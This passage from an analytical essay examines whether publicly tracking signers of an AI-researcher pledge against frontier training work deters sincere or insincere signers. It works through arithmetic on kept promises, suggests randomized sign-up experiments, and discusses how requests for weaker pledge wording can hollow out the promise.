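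The share of signers who stayed anonymous suggests how many a tracker might lose if it required public names. If everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously had refused to sign instead, the petition would have lost 24% of its signers, and the break-even rate would be 65%. The early version of "We Will Not Be Divided" would have lost about half. Some of those people would surely have signed by name if required, so the real losses would be smaller. But a pledge with yearly checks might deter more people than a petition does.

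Tracking also can help most when signers often break the pledge. If 90% would keep it without tracking, losing more than one signer in ten means fewer signers keep it, even if everyone who remains does. Unfortunately, the organiser can't know how many signers are keeping the pledge until somebody checks.

An organiser who wants to show that researchers' promises mean something could sensibly prefer a tracked pledge, even if it led to fewer kept promises. With tracking, 700 signers and a 65% rate would produce 455 kept promises, compared with 500 in the untracked pledge. But nobody would know about the 500, since nobody would have checked, while the public would have some reason to believe the 455.

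### Would the missing signers have broken it anyway?

Tracking may mostly put off people who weren't going to keep the pledge, in which case the organiser loses only insincere signatures. How strong a defence of tracking this is depends on who the 300 are.

| The 300 people put off | Left who would keep it anyway | Left who would otherwise break it | How many of those must change to reach 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
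| All would have broken it | 500 | 200 | None |
| Half would have kept it | 350 | 350 | 150 (43%) |
| All would have kept it | 200 | 500 | 300 (60%) |

If all 300 people deterred from signing would have broken the pledge, as many people keep it with tracking as without, even if nobody's conduct improves, and any improvement adds to that number. The objection is then completely right. But the share of signers who keep the pledge would also rise from 50% to 71% just because those 300 didn't sign, so the rise wouldn't be evidence that tracking improved anyone's conduct.

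Some of the people deterred by publicity would probably be sincere, because people avoid exposure for two different reasons. Martin, the safety researcher in the invented codebook, might decline to sign because he expects to adapt his method for a model above the threshold. Losing him makes the list more accurate. Dina, the chemist who works from home, might decline because she fears that her employer would stop sending her work, although she fully intends to keep her word. The case of the EPA's probationary staff suggests that people with the least protection are the most exposed to retaliation, and there is no reason to think they are less sincere than anybody else.

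Even if Dina doesn't sign, she may still avoid the work she would have pledged not to do. If most people who keep a pledge would have behaved the same way without it, tracking mainly reduces how many people sign, not how many avoid the work. Losing signatures matters less to an organiser who only wants to change what people do than to one who wants to show a government how many researchers refuse certain work.

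An organiser could measure part of this before deciding. The sign-up page could tell a random half of visitors that they will be asked about their conduct every year, and the other half only that they may be sent one question later. The difference in sign-ups would show how many people are put off by yearly checks. After two years, the organiser could ask everyone who signed the same question. If a higher share of signers kept their promises in the group with yearly checks, the reason could be better conduct or a more committed group of signers, so the organiser should also compare the number of kept promises per visitor.

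To find out whether checking changes conduct, she would need to start with people who have already signed. She could tell a random half of them about the new checks, which would come closer to the Michigan experiment, where nobody could choose which letter to get. Some would then withdraw, and she would have to keep them in the comparison if they agreed, or the results would again depend on who chose to stay. She would also need evidence besides people's own answers, since signers who know they are being checked have more reason to lie.

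### Asking for a weaker promise

People who dislike exposure can give less to avoid it instead of refusing outright. In La Raja's second survey, some people who learned that the names of donors giving more than $50 would appear on the Internet offered exactly $50, or $25, where they might otherwise have offered $100. The average offer fell from $101 to $48.

Signers could do the same with wording. Suppose senior researchers tell the organiser that they will accept yearly checks only if she changes "I will not work on training systems above threshold T" to "I will carefully consider the risks before working on such systems". All 1,000 people then sign, and 95% report that they kept the promise. By the arithmetic above, 950 kept promises are better than 500. But the counts are comparable only if the promise is the same, and the reworded pledge may not have stopped anybody from doing anything.

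Some requests for weaker wording are worth accepting. An engineer might object that "support" could mean almost anything, and offer instead to promise that she will not adapt a model to select targets. Her version covers less, but she knows what she is promising and a tracker can score it. A request to exempt existing projects can also be reasonable if the exemption has an end date. The organiser should be more suspicious of changes that make the promise vaguer instead of narrower, since a vague promise protects the signer mainly by making it impossible to judge whether she kept it.

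The organiser could also offer two versions, one with the threshold and one with a narrower promise, and show which one each person signed. Some people who would have signed the stronger version would probably choose the weaker one. But readers would at least see how many people chose the weaker one, which they couldn't if she had offered only that version.
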